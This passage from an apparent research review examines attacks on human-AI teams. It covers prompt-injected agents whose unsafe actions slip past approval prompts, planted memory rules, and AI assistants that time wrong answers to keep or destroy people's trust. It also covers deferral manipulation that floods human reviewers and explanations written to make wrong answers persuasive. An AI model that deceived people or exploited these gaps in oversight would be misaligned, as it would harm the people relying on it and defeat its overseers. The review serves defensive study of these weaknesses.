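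Li and colleagues also conclude that experts can be more vulnerable than others. Participants with advanced technical expertise noticed 6.8% of attacks after the one-time notice, compared with 9.6% for the rest. There is no sign that expertise protected them, but the gap is too small to show that it made them more vulnerable. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 17 of 21 people with programming and cybersecurity experience did not notice security flaws that a tampered assistant had put in their code.

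### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they do something with consequences, such as sending a file. This gives the person a chance to stop an attack that has already misled the AI. Whether the person can stop it depends on what information the request includes.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the attachment. The agent then asks to send the attachment to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file's name is unremarkable. Someone could read this request carefully and find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in an earlier step.

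Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers act as reviewers. Each used one of four displays and decided on 12 requests, six harmless and six unsafe.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
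| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Participants could tell unsafe requests from harmless ones to some extent even with the short description, partly because some violations were visible in the request itself. Most of the improvement came from more information. The arrangement in the last row may have helped further. Its adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. In cases that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

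Even with the best display, participants let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The share could well be higher in real use, because reviewing was the participants' only job and half the requests they saw were unsafe. An office worker might go weeks without seeing an attack and start to check less, as people do with any dependable system. The displays also contained accurate facts about what the agent had done. If the software that supplies those facts misses a violation, the person won't see it in the display.

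People may not read the requests at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request did not show the command's effect in a way the user could judge. The reports are not a representative sample, so they do not show how many users switch off approval. Those who do probably want to save time, since an agent may ask hundreds of times in a session, and 200 requests at 33 seconds each would take nearly two hours. With approval off, ℓ is zero for every action the agent takes, so the user's skill makes no difference.

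### Looking without finding

People can examine an AI's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

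Those defects were ordinary faults chosen by the researchers, not attacks. The finding is still relevant to attacks because an attacker has good reason to prefer errors that general checks miss.

More efficient checking can also give people false confidence, so that they don't look again. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and co-workers in which a display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

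### Whether people follow their own judgement

The fourth premise is the hardest to test because a researcher has to know what a person would have answered without the AI. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues asked participants for their own answer first. Accepting a manipulated ranking of job applicants counts against the premise only if the participant preferred another applicant and gave in, but the participant may never have formed a view.

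The best available estimate comes from studies of ordinary wrong advice. The 46 physicians in the 2026 study kept a correct answer about 65% of the time when a language model contradicted it. That rate may be different under attack. An attacker who controls the wording can make a wrong answer more convincing than an accidental error, but a clumsy attack could produce an answer so strange that people reject it at once.

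Li and colleagues found that participants who doubted the assistant's correctness during a task noticed 23.2% of attacks, while those who trusted it noticed 7.0%. Doubt might have led people to question the AI, but it is equally possible that noticing something wrong made them trust it less. Another of their analyses gives some support to the second explanation, because trust before the experiment made almost no difference to the noticing rate (8.2% with low trust and 8.3% with high trust). Yet the 85 people who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust than the 218 who did not (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). Overall, being sceptical beforehand seems to offer weak protection.

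Knowing that a task was dangerous did not help much either. Participants rated the medical task the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed few of the attacks in it.

### Older models and newer ones

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest available. Zhou and colleagues attacked a single diagnostic model. They reduced mammograms of up to 4096 by 3328 pixels to 1728 by 1408 because their network became unstable with larger images. They expect better generators to produce alterations that are harder to recognise. Two of the radiologists also read images at a still lower resolution. Both were more accurate overall, but only one was better at recognising altered images, so the effect of resolution on people is unclear.

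Li and colleagues ran their tasks with GPT-4o, and Tang and colleagues tested agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may follow planted instructions less often. That would raise A, the AI's accuracy under attack, but would not by itself make people better at catching the attacks that still succeed.

The findings about people will probably hold for longer. People missed the attacks in Li and colleagues' experiment largely because they were concentrating on the task and had not read the source material, and a better model would not change either of these. Before the experiment, the researchers found that six language models behaved similarly in their tasks, so a quirk of GPT-4o is less likely to explain why so few people noticed the attacks.

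### Where people do catch attacks

Human review worked much better in *VerificAgent* (2025), which describes an agent that saves rules for later use. Automatic filters stopped 47 of 60 attempts to plant harmful rules, and human reviewers removed the other 13 before the agent could rely on them. One planted rule was never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files.

The circumstances favoured the reviewers. They saw the planted text itself, in plain language, as part of their routine review, and did not need to reconstruct earlier steps to see that the rule was harmful. The second and third premises are most likely to hold together in this situation, because the attack is obvious to a person and the person is looking directly at it. In the invoice case, however, the harmful text was in a supplier's note that the user never opened, and the user saw only an innocent-looking request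 to send a file.

The perfect record could be partly luck, since reviewers who miss one planted rule in five would still catch all 13 about 5% of the time. But it suggests that when a person reviews may matter more than how much they review. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, a study of 48 people who supervised agents on live websites in four different ways. The supervision strategy affected how often agents did something problematic more reliably than it affected whether people corrected problems once they were visible. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people did not improve as much at stopping the ones that remained. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed, and an attacker will try to make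 that moment look routine.

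## Attacks aimed at the person's trust and workload

Some attacks target the person on the team. They change how much people rely on the AI, or leave them too little time to check its work.

An attacker can target reliance by getting people to follow a bad AI or to abandon a good one. In the worked example, the clinician scores 80% alone and normally scores 89.5% with her AI. An attacker who gets her to ignore the AI removes the 9.5 points it normally adds. The score falls no further because she still reads each scan herself. The loss continues after the attacker has stopped, and engineers who test the AI then will find nothing wrong with it.

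An attacker who wants the person reading the scans to follow a bad AI has to keep the AI inaccurate, but can do more damage. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50% and she treats its advice as usual, the team reads 67.5% of scans correctly. If the attacker has also made her trust the AI more, so that she reads 99% of scans correctly when the AI is right but only 10% when it is wrong, the team's accuracy falls to 54.5%.

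An attacker who wants the clinician to accept a wrong answer is most likely to succeed on a scan that she finds hard, while one who wants her to lose trust in the AI needs errors that she is sure to recognise. Defending against both is difficult, because a warning that the AI may be compromised helps her to reject bad advice but also makes her more likely to reject good advice, as the second attacker wants.

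### Errors that drive people away

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested which errors most reduce people's trust in an accurate AI. They recruited 225 participants online to sort photographs of birds into nine groups, such as sparrows and gulls. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The AI was 96% accurate on test photographs without interference.

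In the first phase, each participant saw 16 photographs, and Lu and colleagues made the AI misclassify five of them by adding noise. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others chose photographs on which people tend to be confident in their own answer. To find these, they had asked 179 other people to classify birds without an AI, treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence, and trained a second model to predict it. In the second phase, all participants saw the same ten photographs of medium difficulty, and the AI classified them all correctly.

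In the second phase, participants who had seen errors on easy photographs agreed with the AI less often than those who had seen errors on random photographs (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The attack had ended by this phase and the AI was right about all ten photographs, so participants who agreed with it less often were also less accurate.

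The choice of photographs accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Final agreement also depends on how many birds people identify correctly before they see the AI's answer, so a cleaner measure of reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer after first choosing a different one. This measure equals RAIR here because the AI was always right in this phase. The groups did not differ significantly on it, so some of the difference in final agreement could reflect how well people knew birds.

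Every participant saw five attacked photographs, so the experiment can rank two ways of attacking. It can't measure how much either one reduces reliance on the AI, because it had no comparison group whose AI was not attacked.

It also leaves open why errors on easy photographs did more damage. Participants were never told the right answers, so they could recognise an error only from their own knowledge. Half of the 16 photographs were easy, meaning that people tend to be sure about them, so someone with five random errors would have seen two or three on easy photographs. Participants whose errors were all on easy photographs probably noticed more of them. The extra damage may come only from the number of errors people notice, or an error on an easy case may also be worse in itself, but an attacker would choose easy cases under either explanation.

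Lu and colleagues also varied how wrong the AI was. In some groups it gave a random wrong answer, and in others it gave the answer that was least like the bird in the photograph by the AI's own measure of similarity. This made no significant difference, but that is weak evidence that people forgive absurd mistakes, because the researchers suspect that birds far apart on that measure can look alike to people.

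They then designed an attacker that decides case by case whether an attack is worth the penalty for making it. It uses a statistical model to estimate how much a person trusts the AI, based on which advice the person has accepted and rejected so far. When the penalty was moderate, this attacker scored higher than attackers that targeted every case, no cases, half the cases at random, or only the easy ones. It did about as well as attacking every case when the penalty was low, and about as well as never attacking when the penalty was high.

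Lu and colleagues tested this attacker only on simulated people. In the first of two tests, the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the attacker used to predict them, which probably made them easier to predict than real people. The scoring is a bigger problem, because the attacker gained half a point whenever someone rejected the AI's advice, even if the advice was wrong and rejecting it helped the team. A high score for the attacker therefore doesn't mean that the team did badly.

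### Misleading people without losing their trust

An attacker who wants people to follow wrong answers has to use them sparingly, because each error people notice makes them less likely to accept the next one. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested programs that try to do this on 25 teams of three university students.

Each team met in person to play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players picked a difficulty level and answered the question individually. Then they saw the AI's answer, discussed the options in a chat, and divided points among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and the players then learned the correct answer. To divide the points well, the players had to judge who was likely to be right, so the points directly measure reliance.

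For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the last 15 rounds, without the players' knowledge, a program controlled whether the AI answered correctly. The program predicted how the team would divide its points and chose the answer that would do the most harm over the following rounds. When the AI answered wrongly, it gave the same answer as the player with the best record so far, if that player was also wrong.

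For 12 teams, the program used a psychological model to predict the division of points. In this model, trust rises with each success and falls with each failure. For the other 13, the program used a small neural network trained on how earlier teams had divided their points.

Teams facing the neural network scored significantly lower in the attacked rounds than in their first ten (p < 0.01). Teams facing the psychological model also scored lower, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). The abstract of a revised version of *Learning to Lie*, on the ICLR 2026 website, describes both attacks as effective, but the 2025 figures support that claim well only for the neural network.

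Under the neural network's attack, the teams put fewer and fewer points on the AI's answers as the rounds went on (p < 0.001 for the trend). Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust a bad AI, but only after it has done significant harm. They also suspect that people lose a lot of trust in an AI when it gets an easy question wrong, which would fit the bird experiment.

### Strategy or plain inaccuracy?

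An AI that is wrong more often will lower a team's score even if no one times its errors, so the trivia experiment does not show that clever timing caused the loss. For example, if a team always gives the AI 40 of its 100 points and the AI's accuracy falls from 75% to 40%, those points earn an average of 16 instead of 30, although nobody has manipulated the team's trust.

To separate the two explanations, Musaffar and colleagues would have needed another group of teams whose AI made just as many errors, but at random moments. They compared each attack with the same teams' first ten rounds, and no team played all 25 rounds with the AI at its normal accuracy.

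The comparison between the two attacks is inconclusive too. One program may have done more harm because it predicted trust better, or because it gave more wrong answers. The programs also had different goals. The one with the neural network tried to minimise the team's score, while the other tried to maximise the gap between the team's expected scores with and without the AI. Musaffar and colleagues also gave this other program a penalty based on its ratio of right to wrong answers.

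Fatigue is a less likely explanation. Accuracy on easy questions rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 68% in the last 15. It rose from 42% to 44% on medium questions and fell from 36% to 34% on hard ones. Teams chose hard questions 47% of the time in the first ten rounds and 49% in the last 15. Weighted by how often teams chose each level, accuracy rose from about 42% to 45%. If these figures describe the players' own answers, as they appear to, the players were not getting worse at trivia. But the counts add up to 375 rounds, the number 15 teams would play, so they may leave out ten of the 25 teams.

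Musaffar and colleagues also gave several language models the record of each game and asked them to divide the points themselves. The record showed who had been right in earlier rounds, what each player and the AI had answered, and what the players wrote in the chat. It left out the questions because the models might have known the answers. All the models scored significantly lower in the attacked rounds. The researchers had warned the models, but not the students, that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

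DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, did slightly better than the students over the whole game. It and another model of this kind lost the most under attack, mainly because they had done so well before it. The attacking programs had planned their answers around people's behaviour, but they hurt the language models too. This suggests that a good part of the damage came from the AI being wrong more often, and less of it from the programs predicting human trust accurately.

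The players learned the right answer after every round, which gave them a large advantage over most people who work with an AI. A misleading AI could keep people's trust for longer if they didn't get this feedback. But the attacking programs needed the feedback too, because they predicted trust from a record of who had been right. Musaffar and colleagues believe that this requirement and other limits would make their attack largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

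### When an attack does the most harm

If people stop relying on an AI after seeing it fail, the same wrong answer can do more or less harm depending on when it comes. Fan and colleagues explored this in a simulation with no human participants. In their model, reliance is a number that the person updates after each task:

new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest assessment

Here α is the weight the person gives to the past. The latest assessment depends on how well the AI seemed to do on the last task. It can also depend on the person's self-confidence and the risk, complexity and urgency of the task. The person adopts the AI's answer if reliance is at or above a threshold, and otherwise decides alone.

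In the simulation, α is 0.8, reliance starts at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7. Suppose the AI gives a bad answer on the first task and the person assesses it at 0.2. Reliance becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the person does the second task alone. If the AI's answer to that task matches the person's own and the person assesses it at 0.9, reliance rises to 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.724, and the person trusts the AI again on the third task.

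Fan and colleagues consider a person who is wrong 10% of the time and an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose there are ten tasks, and an attack always causes an error when the person is relying on the AI. The expected share of wrong final answers then depends on when the attacks come and how long the person avoids the AI.

| Tasks attacked | What the person does | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
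| None | Relies on the AI throughout | 20% |
| First | Works alone on the other nine | 19% |
| First | Works alone on three, then relies on the AI | 25% |
| Last | Relies on the AI throughout | 28% |
| Last two | Works alone on the tenth | 27% |
| First and last | Works alone on three, then relies on the AI | 33% |

An attack on the first task can leave the person better off than no attack. It causes one certain error, but it also leads the person to rely less on an AI that is less accurate than they are. Each task they then do alone lowers the overall error rate by one percentage point. An attack on the last task can't have this benefit because no tasks follow it.

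Adding an attack can reduce the total harm. Attacking the last two tasks does slightly less harm than attacking only the last, because the first error puts the person on guard for the second. The most harmful pair is one attack at the start and one at the end, with enough good answers in between to restore trust. In the full simulation, which tried different numbers and timings of attacks over ten tasks, the most harmful plan also used only two attacks.

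The 19% figure depends on the person never trusting the AI again. Fan and colleagues rule out any recovery of trust by assuming that people who distrust the AI always judge it to have failed, even when its answer is right. In the reliance example, one good answer was enough for the person to start relying on the AI again, and it would also be enough with an α of 0.2. Fan and colleagues' own analysis of two attacks lets people regain trust partway through. If the person returned to the AI after doing one task alone, an attack on the first task would give 27% wrong answers, almost as many as an attack on the last.

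Fan and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows exactly how the person will react, and that the attack can't mislead the person's own judgement. They assume that the person always trusts the AI at first, and that there is no backup procedure if the AI's answer looks wrong. Their formulas assume that people give little weight to the past, but their simulation gives the past a weight of 0.8. They acknowledge that their fixed update rule is a simplification and that real people vary much more.

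The most important assumption is that the person is more accurate than the AI. If we swap the error rates, so that the person is wrong 20% of the time and the AI 10%, an attack on the first task becomes more harmful than one on the last, because the person does the other nine tasks without the more accurate AI. Without an attack, 10% of final answers are wrong. An attack on the last task raises this to 19%, and one on the first task, with permanent distrust, raises it to 28%.

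Attacks that make people stop relying on the AI are therefore most dangerous for teams that depend on the AI being more accurate than the people. The trivia players, for example, were between 40% and 50% accurate, while the AI was 75% accurate. The simulation gives no reliable error rates for any real team, but it shows that an attacker's best timing depends on who is more accurate and how quickly people forgive the AI's mistakes, both of which researchers could measure.

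### Flooding the reviewer

Many organisations have an AI decide clear cases and pass unclear ones to a person, which researchers call deferral. Tag and colleagues propose an attack that makes so many ordinary cases look unclear that the person can't keep up. They call it a dual denial of decision attack because it can use up the computer's resources as well as the person's.

Suppose a reviewer can clear 30 cases an hour and the AI normally defers 20 an hour to them. An attack raises the number deferred to 40. The queue grows by ten cases an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 80 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the attack then stops, the reviewer has only ten cases an hour of spare capacity, so clearing the backlog takes another eight hours.

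The attacker may not have to alter many cases. If the AI handles 400 cases an hour and defers 5% of them to a reviewer, making another 5% look unclear doubles the reviewer's work.

An attack can also cause long delays without exceeding the reviewer's capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of cases a reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. If the reviewer can clear 30 cases an hour, the average is 6 minutes with 20 arrivals an hour, 20 minutes with 27, and an hour with 29. A manager who checked only whether the reviewer was keeping up might not notice anything wrong.

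The reviewer could try to avoid a backlog by working faster, spending a minute and a half on each case instead of two minutes to keep up with 40 an hour. If the hurry lowered accuracy from 90% to 80%, errors would rise from 2 an hour to 8, because both the number of cases and the error rate would double. The organisation could instead drop a quarter of the deferred cases at random, but then 5 of the 20 cases an hour that really needed a person would go without review.

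Tag and colleagues also expect the extra work to make people easier to mislead. They cite research in which mental performance declined significantly over tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes. An attacker could start with the flood and send the important case once the reviewer is tired. The AI's low confidence might also unsettle a clinician who is used to clear answers and lead her to order unnecessary tests or call in a colleague whom other patients need.

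Their examples show what an attacker might gain:

- At an airport, an attacker could get the automated gates to refer large numbers of ordinary travellers to border officers, which would draw security staff away from other areas.
- In an emergency loan programme, suspicious wording in applications could send many of them to human reviewers. People in urgent need would then wait longer for their money.
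- A partly automated car could keep handing control back to the driver without good reason. Sudden handovers are dangerous at speed, and drivers might stop using the system, so an attack on workload can also make people abandon a good AI.

Tag and colleagues propose this attack but did not test it on people or on a working system, and they leave how vulnerable teams are as a question for future research. Their argument assumes that a case that confuses the AI will also take a person much time, which is doubtful. Suppose the reviewer spends two minutes on each of the 20 cases that are really unclear, but only 20 seconds on each of the 20 that the attacker has altered, because a person can see at once that nothing is wrong. The hour's work then takes less than 47 minutes, and no backlog forms.

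The attack is therefore strongest when the altered cases are hard for people too. Tag and colleagues say researchers have not yet established whether an attacker can make inputs that affect the machine and the person at the same time. Easy cases could still do some harm, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of them may stop looking closely. Tag and colleagues suggest monitoring reviewers' workload and mixing in cases with known answers to check how well reviewers are coping.

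### Changing who gets the case

An overload attack works only if the attacker can influence which cases the AI defers. Experiments suggest that small changes to an input can do this. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems that choose between a main model and several experts. For each case, an allocation model scores the main model and every expert, then sends the case to the one with the highest score. It is trained to minimize a combined penalty for wrong answers and for consulting experts.

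Montreuil and colleagues attacked only the allocation of cases between the main model and the experts. They assumed that the answers each would give stayed the same, so all the damage came from sending cases to the wrong one. One attack was designed to move each case away from its best handler, and the other to send cases to a particular expert. An attacker might choose an expert who is weak, or an accomplice who gets paid for each case.

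In the main experiment, the system sorted images into 100 categories with help from three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its assigned categories, but the third was weak overall because it was assigned only a few. Montreuil and colleagues compared an existing allocation method with their own, which they trained so that small changes to an image would have little effect on the scores.

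| Attack | Existing method | Defended method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Away from the best handler | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Under attack, the existing method's accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points, although no handler had become worse at the task. A hospital that tested its AI and its specialists separately would miss this weakness. The defended method lost much less accuracy under attack but was 5.8 points less accurate when there was no attack. Based on these figures, the defended method would be the better choice if attackers altered more than about 15% of images to move them away from their best handler, or more than about 10% to send them to the weak expert.

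In two other experiments, the defence reduced performance less when there was no attack. When the system located and labelled objects in photographs, it scored 44.4 with the existing method and 43.9 with the defended one without an attack. An attack lowered these scores to 9.7 and 39.0. When the system estimated house prices, both methods had an average error of 0.17 without an attack. Steering cases to the weak expert raised the error to 0.41 with the existing method but only 0.18 with the defended one.

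The experts in these experiments were simulated, by a rule in the image-sorting experiment and by trained models in the others. A heart specialist who received a scan of a broken wrist would see the mistake and pass the scan on, which the simulated experts couldn't do. People might limit the damage from wrong allocation better than these results suggest.

The experts' workload could make things worse, though. The abstract of the published paper by Montreuil and colleagues names overloaded experts as a possible harm, but the experiments measured only the quality of the answers. The simulated experts could handle any number of cases without slowing down or tiring. The results support the first step of the overload attack, in which the attacker changes where cases go, but don't show how this affects the people who receive them.

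An attacker can also keep the AI from deferring a case to a person. Organisations often rely on deferral as a safeguard because they assume the AI will be unsure when something is wrong with a case. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that learn to answer and to defer at the same time, and reports that small changes to an input can alter both the answer and the decision to defer. If one change did both, the AI could give a wrong answer with enough confidence that no reviewer would see the case. An attacker could also flood reviewers with harmless cases to keep them busy while the harmful one went through.

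## What explanation, transparency and fairness do for robustness

Tag and colleagues complained that researchers had studied explanation, transparency and fairness but neglected robustness. The neglect would matter less if those three also protected a team when its AI fails, and they might. An explanation gives the AI's reasons for an output, so a person might notice when the reasons are bad. Transparency about an AI's reliability could help people judge when to check it. Fairness means that the team is about as accurate for one group as for another, and testing for it could reveal faults that don't show up in the team's average accuracy.

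### Explanations that persuade

Suppose an AI labels a restaurant review positive and highlights the word "great" in the phrase "not great". Anyone who reads the phrase will see the mistake. If explanations usually made mistakes this easy to see, they would raise w, a person's accuracy when the AI is wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested the effect of explanations on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, so that copying it would not be the best strategy. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and on 65% of the 20 test questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.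 Each condition had about 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when the AI also explained its answer by showing the words behind it. The one-point difference was not statistically significant, and explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

That average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. This tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Such a change can make a team less robust without affecting its normal score. Suppose explanations raise c, accuracy with correct advice, by 1 point and lower w, accuracy with wrong advice, by 5. If the AI is right 84% of the time, the gain and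 loss almost cancel out. If a fault cuts the AI's accuracy to 50%, the team with explanations does 2 points worse than the team without them.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People followed the AI less on those reviews, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so a reader who simply became more suspicious would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

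### Biased models and heatmaps

Jabbour and co-workers tested explanations of models with a much more serious fault. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. For some patients, the clinicians saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. For the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density outside the lungs.

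Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps for both models, so the drop between the models barely changed, from 14.2 points without heatmaps to 13.5 with them. The benefit with the biased model was not statistically significant, but its interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

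A heatmap that highlights areas outside the lungs warns a clinician of the model's bad reasoning only if she knows what the colours mean and works out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. Even then, she still has to decide from the X-ray and the laboratory results whether this patient has pneumonia, as she would have without the heatmap.

### When checking becomes cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and that overreliance is therefore not an unavoidable human bias. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance, and explanations reduced it in some conditions.

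The same explanation can help or harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person believes the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and each wrong answer costs her $1. A check that catches every error saves her 10 cents on average, so she will check only if the effort is worth less than that to her. An explanation that cuts the effort from 15 cents' worth to 5 makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also convinces her that the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, she will expect checking to save 2 cents, which is less than the effort is worth, and she won't check.

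This fits much of the evidence. Anyone can trace a suggested route through a maze by eye, whereas the heatmaps left the diagnosis as hard as before. Explanations also helped when Bansal and colleagues had people judge book reviews. People who saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted were about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could have judged those reviews correctly alone, and the researchers suspect that participants saw clear mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. But people without explanations saw the same mistakes, so the highlights may have made the mistakes easier to spot.

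Explanations have had mixed effects on clinicians' performance. Of the 13 studies Jackson and colleagues found that measured this, five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In one experiment from the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

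In the skin cancer study, Wies and colleagues report 359 cases in which the AI was right and the clinician's first diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians rejected the AI's correct diagnosis in 170 of these cases when it came without an explanation and in 160 when it came with one. This small gain in c helps when the AI is working normally, but not when it is wrong.

These studies differ in many ways besides how much effort checking takes. Only the maze experiments varied that effort deliberately, so it is the most plausible reason for the mixed results, but it has not been established.

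### Explanations on unfamiliar cases

People might use explanations best on cases unlike the AI's training data, where its reasoning is most likely to be visibly wrong. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 people on each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and to guess a person's profession from a short biography.

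To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, or only on longer biographies. They then also tested it on younger defendants and shorter biographies.

| Task | AI, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
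| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

Some participants saw which features had influenced the AI's prediction. Others could also change a defendant's age or number of arrests, or delete words from a biography, and watch the prediction change. These interactive explanations did not make teams more accurate, although they made participants in the two crime tasks more likely to find the AI's help useful. Participants with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, and the rest took about 7. In an exploratory analysis of the crime tasks, participants with interactive explanations were also more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

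This may be because of the nature of the crime tasks. Nobody can verify from a defendant's profile that he will be arrested next year, so exploring the model takes effort without giving the person a way to check the answer.

More encouragingly, people in the crime tasks agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. But they also agreed with the AI less often overall on unfamiliar cases, so they may have become warier in general without recognising particular errors.

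### Explanations written to deceive

If an explanation can lead people to accept an AI's accidental error, an attacker can write one to get them to accept a wrong answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies an attack in which the attacker controls only how the explanation justifies the AI's wrong answer, leaving the question and the answer unchanged.

The study's 205 participants came from an American university and an online platform. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the AI's answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote all the explanations from templates, and the researchers removed the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

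The templates varied the type of reasoning (such as an analogy or a series of steps), the evidence (such as citations, statistics or a formal proof), the tone (neutral, flattering or sympathetic) and the layout (plain or with visual emphasis).

Fan and colleagues measured the "trust miscalibration gap", which is average trust in wrong answers minus average trust in right ones. People who could tell the two apart would have a strongly negative gap. A gap of zero means people trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more.

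Across all questions, participants trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones. The paper's claim that trust was nearly identical (4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones) applies only to the roughly 65% of ratings that participants based on the explanation. When they relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76. Someone who recognises a wrong answer will often cite their own knowledge, so the explanation-based ratings probably leave out many of the people whom the explanation didn't mislead.

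The subject made a large difference.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Trust also depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 and in right ones at 4.98, but on hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. The effort of checking may again be part of the reason. Readers can check a step of logic on the page, but a citation to a medical textbook looks convincing unless they look it up.

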